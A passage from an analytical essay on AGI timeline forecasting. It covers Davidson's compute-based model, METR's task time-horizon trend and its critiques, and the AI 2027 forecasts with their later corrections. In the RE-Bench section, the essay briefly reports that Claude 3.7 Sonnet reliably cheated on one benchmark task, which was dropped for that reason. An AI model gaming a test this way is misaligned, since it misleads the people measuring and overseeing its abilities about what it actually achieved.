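Raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁶ adds a factor of ten to the stretch where AI helps and a factor of 100 before it. At the rates above, these take one year and five years, which matches the six-year delay in the last column. The next thousandfold increase adds another six years with feedback and twelve without. Comparing the two columns doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of feedback, because Davidson also expected spending to grow faster and his event is harder to reach than the "transformative AI" of Bio Anchors.

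In the model, widening the compute gap between 20% and 100% automation brings full automation sooner if the final requirement stays the same, because AI becomes useful for research at a lower level of compute. Someone who expects a gradual transition should therefore expect AGI sooner than someone who assumes the same final requirement but expects a sudden jump.

### Why the early 2030s matter so much

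Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so in these models the chance of reaching it in a given year depends on how much effective compute grows that year. It is now growing fast, partly because AI is taking chips, electricity and skilled staff from other uses. Wiblin argues that if current growth continues, AI will be using a huge share of all three by 2032, with little left to take. Training a single model might by then cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion, which investors may refuse to pay unless AI is already replacing human labour on a large scale. Progress would then depend on building more chip factories and better chips, which takes longer. For this reason, Wiblin calls 2028 to 2032 a make-or-break window.

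A slowdown in compute growth can delay the later part of a forecast much more than its median. Suppose that in late 2026 a forecaster thinks AGI will take up to a trillion times more effective compute than the largest training run so far, and considers each of the twelve tenfold steps equally likely to be the one that reaches AGI. If effective compute grows eightfold a year, the chance that AGI arrives is about 7.5% each year. If growth falls to 2.5-fold a year at the end of 2032, the yearly chance drops to 3.3%. The forecaster's median is then mid-2034, and a quarter of the probability lies after 2041. Without the slowdown, the median would be less than a year earlier, in the second half of 2033, and a quarter of the probability would lie after 2036 instead of 2041.

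The most likely years are therefore the ones before the slowdown, even though the median falls after it. How likely those years are depends on the compute requirement. In Davidson's main simulations, where the requirement is around 10³⁶, only 20% of the probability comes before late 2032, compared with nearly half when the requirement is 10³¹. The slowdown alone is not a reason to expect AGI soon, and for someone who thinks the requirement is far out of reach, it is a reason to expect a long wait.

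AI could also cancel the slowdown by speeding up research on chips and algorithms. In Davidson's simulations, a decade before full automation, chips and algorithms each take about three years to double in efficiency, but in the final year they take less than four months. If AI is doing much of the research by 2030, growth might speed up just as the supply of spare chips runs out.

### Whether current figures fit

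Compute growth has shown no sign of slowing so far. In July 2026 Wiblin reported that the amount of compute available was tripling every year. Davidson had expected growth closer to 1.6-fold a year, because he assumed that worldwide spending on AI computation and the amount of computation per dollar would each double about every three years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that the trends in compute, investment, data and energy can all continue to 2030. It gives nervous investors, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown.

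But the tripling depends heavily on sources of growth that will run out. According to Wiblin, the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only 20% a year. Over the past decade, the price of computation fell by about 30% a year, so a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation each year. If AI had to rely on new machines and better chips alone, its compute would grow perhaps 1.7-fold a year. A thousandfold increase would then take 13 years, compared with just over six at today's rate.

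Spending trends suggest a similar date. Wiblin put the industry's capital spending for 2026 at about $600 billion. By October, the plans Fortune listed for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone totalled as much as $740 billion, about 80% more than the four spent in 2025. If that growth continued, their spending would pass a tenth of world output in 2031. In GATE, spending this much can be a sensible investment because automating all human labour would be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, but real investors want returns sooner. Wiblin estimated that the data centres would need to earn about $600 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course to be earning just over $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the construction boom had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, with more cash going out than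 coming in.

These figures support the argument that growth in inputs will slow, and a date around 2030 looks reasonable. They are less useful for estimating how sharp the slowdown will be. The price of renting older chips has been rising, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to expand faster than 20% a year, although a new chip factory takes about two years to build.

### Objections and replies

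The compute requirement for AGI is a guess, because nobody has trained one and there is no strong reason why an artificial system should need as much computation as a brain or as evolution. Lowering the guess by a factor of 100,000 made Davidson's median a decade earlier. He and Epoch both accept that the figure is highly uncertain, so they sensibly run their models over a wide range of values, though that range is also a guess.

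Erdil and colleagues defend the general approach with an early success. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that computer vision had 1.6 million times less processing power than the part of the human brain that handles vision. At the usual rate of improvement in chips, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and by 2016 computers were about as good as people at some visual tasks. But this one success is weak evidence that the approach can predict when computers will match people at all work.

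Data on today's AI could in principle narrow the range. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy if businesses used it wherever it was profitable. AI companies' revenue is a small fraction of that, which fits his view that the 20% mark is still a long way off, although revenue can lag behind what AI can do. His model predicted investment less well. It has investment surge once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, which would be worth roughly $3 trillion a year, but companies were spending hundreds of billions on data centres when their sales were far lower.

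Another objection is that research may need more than thinking. An AI with an idea for a new algorithm still has to test it on scarce chips. Davidson's model accounts for this by treating computing power for experiments as a separate input, so even an unlimited number of AI researchers can't make progress arbitrarily fast. For chip research, where the limit is physical equipment, he guessed that fully automating the thinking would speed up progress about a hundredfold at most. He admitted that the evidence for these limits was weak. GATE doesn't separate thinking from experiments, since money is its only input to research.

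Neither model includes training data as an input. A company with plenty of chips may still lack good examples of how to run a hospital or repair a boiler, and collecting them could take years. Davidson replied that investment and automation could also increase the supply of data, so the omission might make his dates too early or too late. But he conceded that good data, unlike computing power, was not already doubling every one to three years. Erdil and colleagues think leaving out data could make GATE's dates too early, especially for physical tasks, where gathering data is expensive.

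There may also be a limit on the size of a single training run. Some training steps must happen in sequence, and moving data between chips takes time, so adding chips eventually stops helping. Erdil and colleagues cite research that puts this limit between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. GATE's requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ for full automation counts gains from better algorithms and longer thinking as additional compute. If both gains reach the maximum that GATE's default settings allow, a run of about 10³⁰ actual FLOP would be enough. That is within the estimated range for the limit, so under GATE's own assumptions full automation might be just within reach of today's training methods or just beyond it.

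## What dates follow from extending the trend in task length?

At the growth rates METR's data suggested in March 2025, an AI would reach a time horizon of one work-month between August 2027 and mid-2029, and of one work-year between November 2028 and August 2031. Measurements from late 2026 bring these dates forward to about spring 2027 and mid-2028. These forecasts require a guess about how long a task AGI must be able to complete, rather than how much computing power it needs, and they rely on software tasks that are tidier than most real work.

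### How METR measured the horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The 66 shortest are single steps, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take between a minute and about 30 hours. One of these, a nine-minute task, is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The other seven are open-ended research problems in machine learning, each set at eight hours. A program scores every task.

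To measure how long the tasks take people, METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest ones. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempted most of the others. Together they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

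They then gave 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight attempts at each task, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each model has its own fitted values of *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of *β* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, *h* was 59 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people rather than how long the model worked. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks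 they complete.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). They trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks would shift all the models' horizons in the same direction.

Later checks support that judgement. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but on none between two and four hours. A smooth curve fits this pattern badly. The essay also criticises the large conclusions people were drawing from about 14 tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than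 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

### From one hour to a month or a year

The calculation starts from a one-hour horizon in March 2025. Reaching a target horizon takes log₂(target ÷ one hour) doublings, which is 7.4 for a work-month of 167 hours and 11 for a work-year of 2,000 hours. The wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time, so at seven months per doubling, the horizon reaches a work-month after 52 months.

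| Target | Doublings | Seven months each | Four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 7.4 | mid-2029 | August 2027 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 11 | August 2031 | November 2028 |

The same data therefore give dates up to four years apart. The four-month rate comes from the study's most recent models, which seemed to be improving faster. But Kwa and colleagues had only six models from 2024 and 2025 and weren't confident in that trend.

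Kwa and colleagues' central projection for a month-long horizon was late 2029, with an 80% confidence interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The table's date of mid-2029 is slightly earlier because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the long-run trend line. If progress followed the 2024–2025 trend instead, they put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028. These intervals account for errors in measuring the past trend, but not for the possibility that growth will speed up or slow down, or that the results don't apply to real work. They considered those the larger uncertainties.

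An error in the March 2025 horizon shifts the dates much less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon was half an hour instead of an hour, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time, or four to seven months. If the doubling time is 14 months instead of seven, the date for a one-work-month horizon moves from mid-2029 to late 2033.

### Faster growth since 2024

The trend did turn out faster. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year and 185 days for 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure. It has 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first version.

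| Period | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with first-version figures for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the difference between the two versions comes from the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, the horizon of the late 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different quantity. Still, growth since 2024 was fast in both versions.

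Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in version 1.1. Five more doublings would bring the horizon to a work-month, in September 2027 if each doubling takes 131 days, or in February 2027 if each takes 89 days.

By early 2026, METR's task suite was becoming too easy to measure the best models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to measure its horizon, and the newsletter Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The long tasks were also the least well measured, since people had timed only five of the 31. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates for recent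 models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR needed longer tasks, and in November it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the length was 40 hours in September 2026 and keeps doubling at that rate, it would reach a work-month in spring 2027, after two doublings, and a work-year in mid-2028, after between five and six.

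Forty hours is longer than either rate in the first calculation gives. From one hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months gives about six hours by September 2026, and doubling every four months gives 23. The comparison is rough because the task suite has changed twice, but the slower rate looks clearly wrong for this period.

### What length of task would count as AGI?

Kwa and colleagues chose one month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most experts who are given a month for a task could write large software applications, found startups and make scientific discoveries. New employees also take about a month to learn the job and become useful. But Ngo meant AI that can do this with every kind of task, and METR's trend covers only software and research tasks.

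AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* makes the more basic objection that people don't seem to have time horizons in this sense. Given more time on a hard task, a person usually does better, while an AI's score levels off. METR's data technically gave humans a horizon of about an hour, but only because participants gave up on tasks they had little reason to spend weeks on. The graph therefore has no human level for the AI trend to reach. The group still used the trend in AI 2027, combining it with forecasters' guesses at the horizon a superhuman coder would need.

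Because task length grows exponentially, the dates are less sensitive to these guesses. Starting from one hour in March 2025 and doubling every seven months, task length reaches Lifland's ten years, or 20,000 working hours, in mid-2033. If it doubles every four months, it gets there at the end of 2029. It reaches the top of his range, 1,200 years, in mid-2037 at the slower rate and early 2032 at the faster one. That target is 14,000 times as long as METR's, but reaching it takes only eight more years at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one.

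Even a well-chosen task length for software would not show when AI could do other kinds of mental work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a necessary skill lags behind software by a factor of 1,000, it will reach the chosen length about ten doublings after software does. That is almost six years if each doubling takes seven months, or three years if each takes 3.6 months.

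### Half of the tasks is not reliable work

A model fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, which few employers would accept, but the failures aren't spread evenly across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could safely give it those.

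Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 80% success was a quarter as long as its horizon at 50%. The 80% horizon has been doubling every 213 days, nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success delays each date by two doublings. A month-long horizon would then arrive in late 2030 instead of mid-2029 at the slow rate, and in spring 2028 instead of August 2027 at the fast rate.

If the fitted curve held up to 99% reliability, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 99% horizon would have been about 40 seconds. That is between six and seven doublings shorter than its 50% horizon, so requiring 99% reliability would push the date for month-long tasks back by almost four years at the slow rate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, but its only evidence is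 the 50% and 80% trends.

### How closely the tasks resemble real work

The task lengths are based on how long the tasks took people who were new to them. An employee who has maintained a program for years already knows where a bug is likely to be. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this familiarity matters by giving contractors five real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict. METR therefore treats a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

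The horizon would be 5 to 18 times shorter if it were measured against experienced staff, which would delay the dates by about two to four doublings, or 16 to 29 months at the slow rate. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this problem might shrink as horizons grow, since an AI that can handle a month-long task could learn a project as a new employee does. Other errors in the human times make the horizons too short. METR counts only successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed ones would raise the AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

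The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, they don't involve other people, and a single mistake rarely ruins them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8%. If that continued beyond the range they tested, a research paper's messiness would cut the success rate by around half or more.

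Kwa and colleagues reply that between 2023 and 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the cleaner and the messier ones. If messiness only lowers the starting level without slowing improvement, it delays the dates by a fixed amount, as the stricter success rate does. But the test suite is clean overall, and even its messier tasks are only slightly messy.

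More recent tests on less tidy work show weaker results. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

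In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would amount to about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR-based trend between June and October 2026. This matters more for forecasts because, if it continues, the gap will keep widening and no fixed delay will correct for it.

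However, four months is a short period, and Naam estimated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, instead of using horizons measured by METR. Critics also said that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the AI look worse than it is.

### Whether longer tasks are getting too expensive

An AI that can do a month's work is of little use if it costs more than hiring a person to do it. Ord warned that if costs rise faster than the length of the tasks AI can complete, part of the progress on METR's graph comes from spending more on computing power. Costs were low in METR's original study, where more than 80% of successful attempts cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would be paid for the same work.

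Redwood Research found in 2026 that costs stayed near 3% of human pay on tasks that each model completed close to its 50% horizon. Counting only attempts that cost less than 1/32 of human pay lowered the horizons but left the doubling time at about three months. Ord's cost estimates were much higher because he divided the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon by the horizon alone, although much of that budget is spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

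Despite the 3% figure, paying 30 times as much for an AI may not get a company one that does far longer tasks. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. METR has since tested this on a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that AI agents give better value than people on small budgets but fall behind as the budget grows. So cost is unlikely to delay the dates much beyond those the horizon trend gives, and extra spending is unlikely to bring them much closer.

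### Whether growth is exponential

All the dates so far assume a constant doubling time. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project argues that the doubling time should shrink, because people handle long projects by planning, remembering and breaking the work into stages, and an AI that has these skills needs few new ones for a longer project. Going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks should therefore take more new skills than going from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both steps multiply task length by similar amounts.

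Kwa and colleagues accept a version of this argument. An AGI that could do everything human experts can, on tasks of any length, would by definition have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AGI arrives, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

A small change in the assumed doubling time changes the dates a lot. If the first doubling after March 2025 takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work-month in spring 2028 and a work-year in spring 2029. The doubling times can't add up to more than 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so all the remaining doublings fit into the next two years and the horizon becomes infinite in January 2031. With a constant doubling time of seven months, it would reach a work-year seven months after that.

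METR tested a curve of this general type on the data up to March 2025 and found that an ordinary exponential fitted better. The faster growth since then could mean the doubling time is shrinking, or that it dropped once, when companies began training models to carry out long sequences of actions. Kwa and colleagues thought this training would probably speed up the trend but might be a one-time gain. They expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, but expected AI's contribution to research to speed it up once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons are now about that long, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the speed-up has begun.

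Equal steps on the graph may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour, so much of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 was over the easy stretch. The rise to five hours by the end of 2025 was over the harder stretch, so it was a bigger advance than it looks on the graph. A forecast of month-long tasks depends on how hard it is to go from a week to a month, and most of the tasks Fithian analysed are much shorter.

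## How did AI 2027 and its successor model reach their dates?

In April 2025, the forecast behind AI 2027 gave median dates between 2027 and 2033 for a superhuman coder, depending on the method and the forecaster. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it in December, gave dates three to five years later, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than news about AI. During 2026, the forecasters moved their dates earlier in response to news about AI. By November, they thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

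### Extending the time horizon

The simpler of the two April methods extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland required a horizon of ten years, which is just over 16 doublings from there, and Jurkovic required a month and a half, which is about ten doublings. They estimated that each doubling took 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9), a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster growth of the newest models.

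They then estimated how the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45% probability to it staying constant and 45% to it shrinking by 10% with each doubling, while Jurkovic gave 50% and 40%. Both gave 10% to it lengthening. They added about four months because a superhuman coder must also be fast and cheap, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released.

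Finally, the model includes AI speeding up AI research. In Lifland's inputs, AI made algorithms improve about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and a superhuman coder would make them improve 8.5 times as fast, with the speed-up growing between those two points. In the model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up.

This contribution has a large effect on the date. The table uses the median for each of Lifland's inputs. The AI Futures Project reported the dates in the last column, and the others follow from the figures above.

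| Doubling time | Without AI's help | With AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | mid-2031 | September 2028 |
| 10% shorter each time | mid-2028 | January 2027 |

Across all the simulations, with varying inputs, Lifland's median was August 2027. Jurkovic's was also in 2027, although Lifland required a horizon 80 times as long. The six extra doublings take less than eight months because the doubling time shrinks, whereas they would take more than two years if it stayed constant.

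### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method, which starts from a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. In a typical task, the AI has to improve a piece of code for training models, and a program scores the result. People who spent eight hours on each task had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. The forecasters used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because models could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

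AI 2027 defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what its forecasters expected from the best human. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores, with an assumed ceiling of around 2.0, reached 1.5 in 2026. For the simulations, each forecaster chose a range of dates instead of using this result. Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic used August 2025 to November 2026.

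An AI that saturates RE-Bench might still be far from replacing a company's engineers, because the benchmark's tasks are short, don't require knowledge of a large program, and let the AI check its score at any time. The forecasters therefore listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
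|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Programs of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague goal, without tests to check its work | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
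| Sum of these medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected month-long tasks to come sooner than either of the others did, yet its total is the largest by far. It used the same range as Lifland for RE-Bench, so the four years between Lifland's final date of 2028 and FutureSearch's 2032 come from the later steps. The biggest disagreement is over work without feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Many of the agents' gains came from adjusting settings and checking the result. An engineer at a company often has no score to check and has to satisfy dozens of colleagues whose goals conflict and change.

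Lifland thought an AI able to finish a month-long project would already have picked up most of the skills for vaguer work. He also admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly affected the real world less than he expected, and his 80% interval for this gap ran from less than a month to almost four years. Jurkovic used METR's data, in which models' success on the messier half of the longer tasks lagged their success on the cleaner half by about seven months. On the shorter tasks, the lag was 15 months. He then reduced his estimate because he expected models to learn some of the same skills from long projects.

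None of these estimates could be checked in 2025, since no AI had reached the point where the gaps begin. The model also magnifies the disagreement. It halves the growth of computing power from 2029 if no superhuman coder has arrived, and slows the growth in human researchers from about 2028. The larger a forecaster's gap estimates, the more of the work is left to do at the slower pace, while small enough gaps are closed before the slowdown.

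The last step was a personal adjustment for things outside the models, such as geopolitics. All three forecasts moved later.

| Superhuman coder: median and 80% interval | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
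| All-things-considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Each forecaster's interval is wide enough to contain the other two medians. Someone who accepted the whole method could reasonably have forecast 2027 or 2033.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025, the physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied at length that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

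titotal's main target was the shrinking doubling time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. The starting horizon makes no difference. An AI that could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds in March 2025 would also reach an infinite horizon in December 2028.

The reply was that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the starting doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with a much longer doubling time. This answers the nanosecond example. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, and if each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, the first would take 16 years and an infinite horizon would be more than 160 years away.

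How fast the doubling time shrinks is uncertain, but in every simulation where it shrank, the April model had each doubling take exactly 10% less time than the one before. Without AI's help, reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon would take until mid-2029 if the figure were 5%, or mid-2027 if it were 15%. titotal showed that several different curves fit the past data about equally well and lead to very different futures. AI Futures Project agreed, and said its case for faster-than-exponential growth depended mostly on conceptual arguments, such as that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite horizon. After more thought, it considered the original 45% probability of such growth too low.

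Lifland also checked the 10% figure against his own intuition. He estimated how much harder some increases in task length were than others, without knowing what his answers implied for the curve. His comparison of going from one hour to four with going from one week to four implied that each doubling was 7% easier than the last. His comparison of weeks with years implied 30%. His estimates therefore suggested that 10% was too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, but he found no better curve that was as simple.

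Another objection came from a physicist commenting at AI Futures Project, who argued that an AI can be superhuman without an infinite time horizon. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career programming has programmed for ten years, so an AI that reliably handles ten-year tasks is already superhuman. The commenter added that chess programs have improved steadily since they overtook people, yet nobody thinks they can solve infinitely long puzzles. Kokotajlo's team replied that an exponential trend with a lower requirement was a reasonable alternative, and that users could choose it in the new model.

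titotal's second complaint was that the RE-Bench curve was both weak and irrelevant. The forecasters had guessed the ceiling of 2.0, which is above the level they were trying to date, and trying ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 could not test whether scores might stop short of 1.5. AI Futures Project defended the guess, since METR's estimates of the best possible scores supported it. But it accepted that the write-up should have made clearer that the simulations used the forecasters' adjusted dates, and that it had joined the benchmark and time-horizon parts of the model badly.

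AI 2027's website showed a steep curve of future time horizons, and members of the team later posted it with new models' results to show that AI was on track. The curve came from a simplified calculation meant to match the scenario, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, rather than from the timelines model, so comparing new results with it did not test the model's forecast. The calculation also had a bug that made growth in 2025 too steep. The group apologised but argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the new results would have been even further ahead of the timelines model's central path.

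The most consequential mistake was in the code for how much AI speeds up research. Lifland had meant the benefit from AI, the part of the speed-up above 1, to grow at a steady percentage rate, but the code applied steady growth to the whole speed-up. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the model had research running 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87 times. For earlier years, the faulty code implied that AI slowed research down. Fixing this mistake alone moved the median nine months later.

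Another critic, Peter Johnson, helped find a larger problem. The model had left out diminishing returns, which make each further improvement in algorithms harder to find. Correcting that in May 2025 moved Lifland's time-horizon median 13 months later. Together, all the fixes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

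titotal drew the conclusion that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. Lifland answered that people can't avoid betting on a date. Someone who starts law school without thinking about AGI is in effect assuming it is far away, and a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. The group also pointed out that correcting some key inputs to Davidson's model had moved its date by about ten years. These are good reasons to publish a model, but weaker reasons to trust its output. After the corrections, the model's date was almost the same as Lifland's personal median of 2030, which he had reached partly by assuming that the model contained mistakes.

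### The AI Futures Model

The successor model still starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon required for full coding automation, but it makes the horizon depend on effective compute instead of the date. The horizon therefore grows more slowly when growth in the supply of chips or researchers slows, and faster when AI speeds up research.

Once the Automated Coder arrives, the main limit on progress is research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. AI can write the code for any experiment, but the company has a limited number of chips to run experiments on. The model estimates how quickly AI's taste improves and when it matches the best human's, the milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. After that, better taste helps AI find further improvements, but those improvements also get harder to find. In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's inputs, better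 taste is enough for each doubling of AI's research speed-up to take less time than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and further acceleration needs more chips.

AI Futures Project compared the old and new models by setting every input to Lifland's median and assuming a shrinking doubling time in both. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

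| Reason for the later date | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

Only about seven months of the five years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old inputs had implied. Two corrections caused the first delay. One was to account for diminishing returns. In the old model, an AI that doubled the speed of research would have kept software improving twice as fast forever. The other lowered the estimate of how much AI helps along the way, and about half of that reduction came from fixing the bug that titotal found.

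The new model's dates still depend heavily on how quickly doublings get easier. Kokotajlo found that assuming every doubling is equally hard would move his date for the Automated Coder from about 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also used the faster four-month doubling time. Thomas Kwa of METR reported that changing this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049, and he doubted that anyone could estimate it well.

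Kwa's own model leaves out the time horizon and has eight inputs instead of 33. He assumed that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026 and that the share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. With inputs in the middle of his ranges, reaching 99% takes about two million times more effective compute. He also assumed that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improve fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and would reach that level in late 2031. His full simulation, in which growth in computing power slows after 2029 and AI speeds up research, gives 2032.

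The simpler model also gives a date in the early 2030s, which is some support for the complex one. But Kwa took many of his inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around, and called them educated guesses. His most useful result may be from the sensitivity test, where he had to assume both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to get a date after 2036 without a barrier to progress or a deliberate slowdown.

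### How the forecasters' own dates moved

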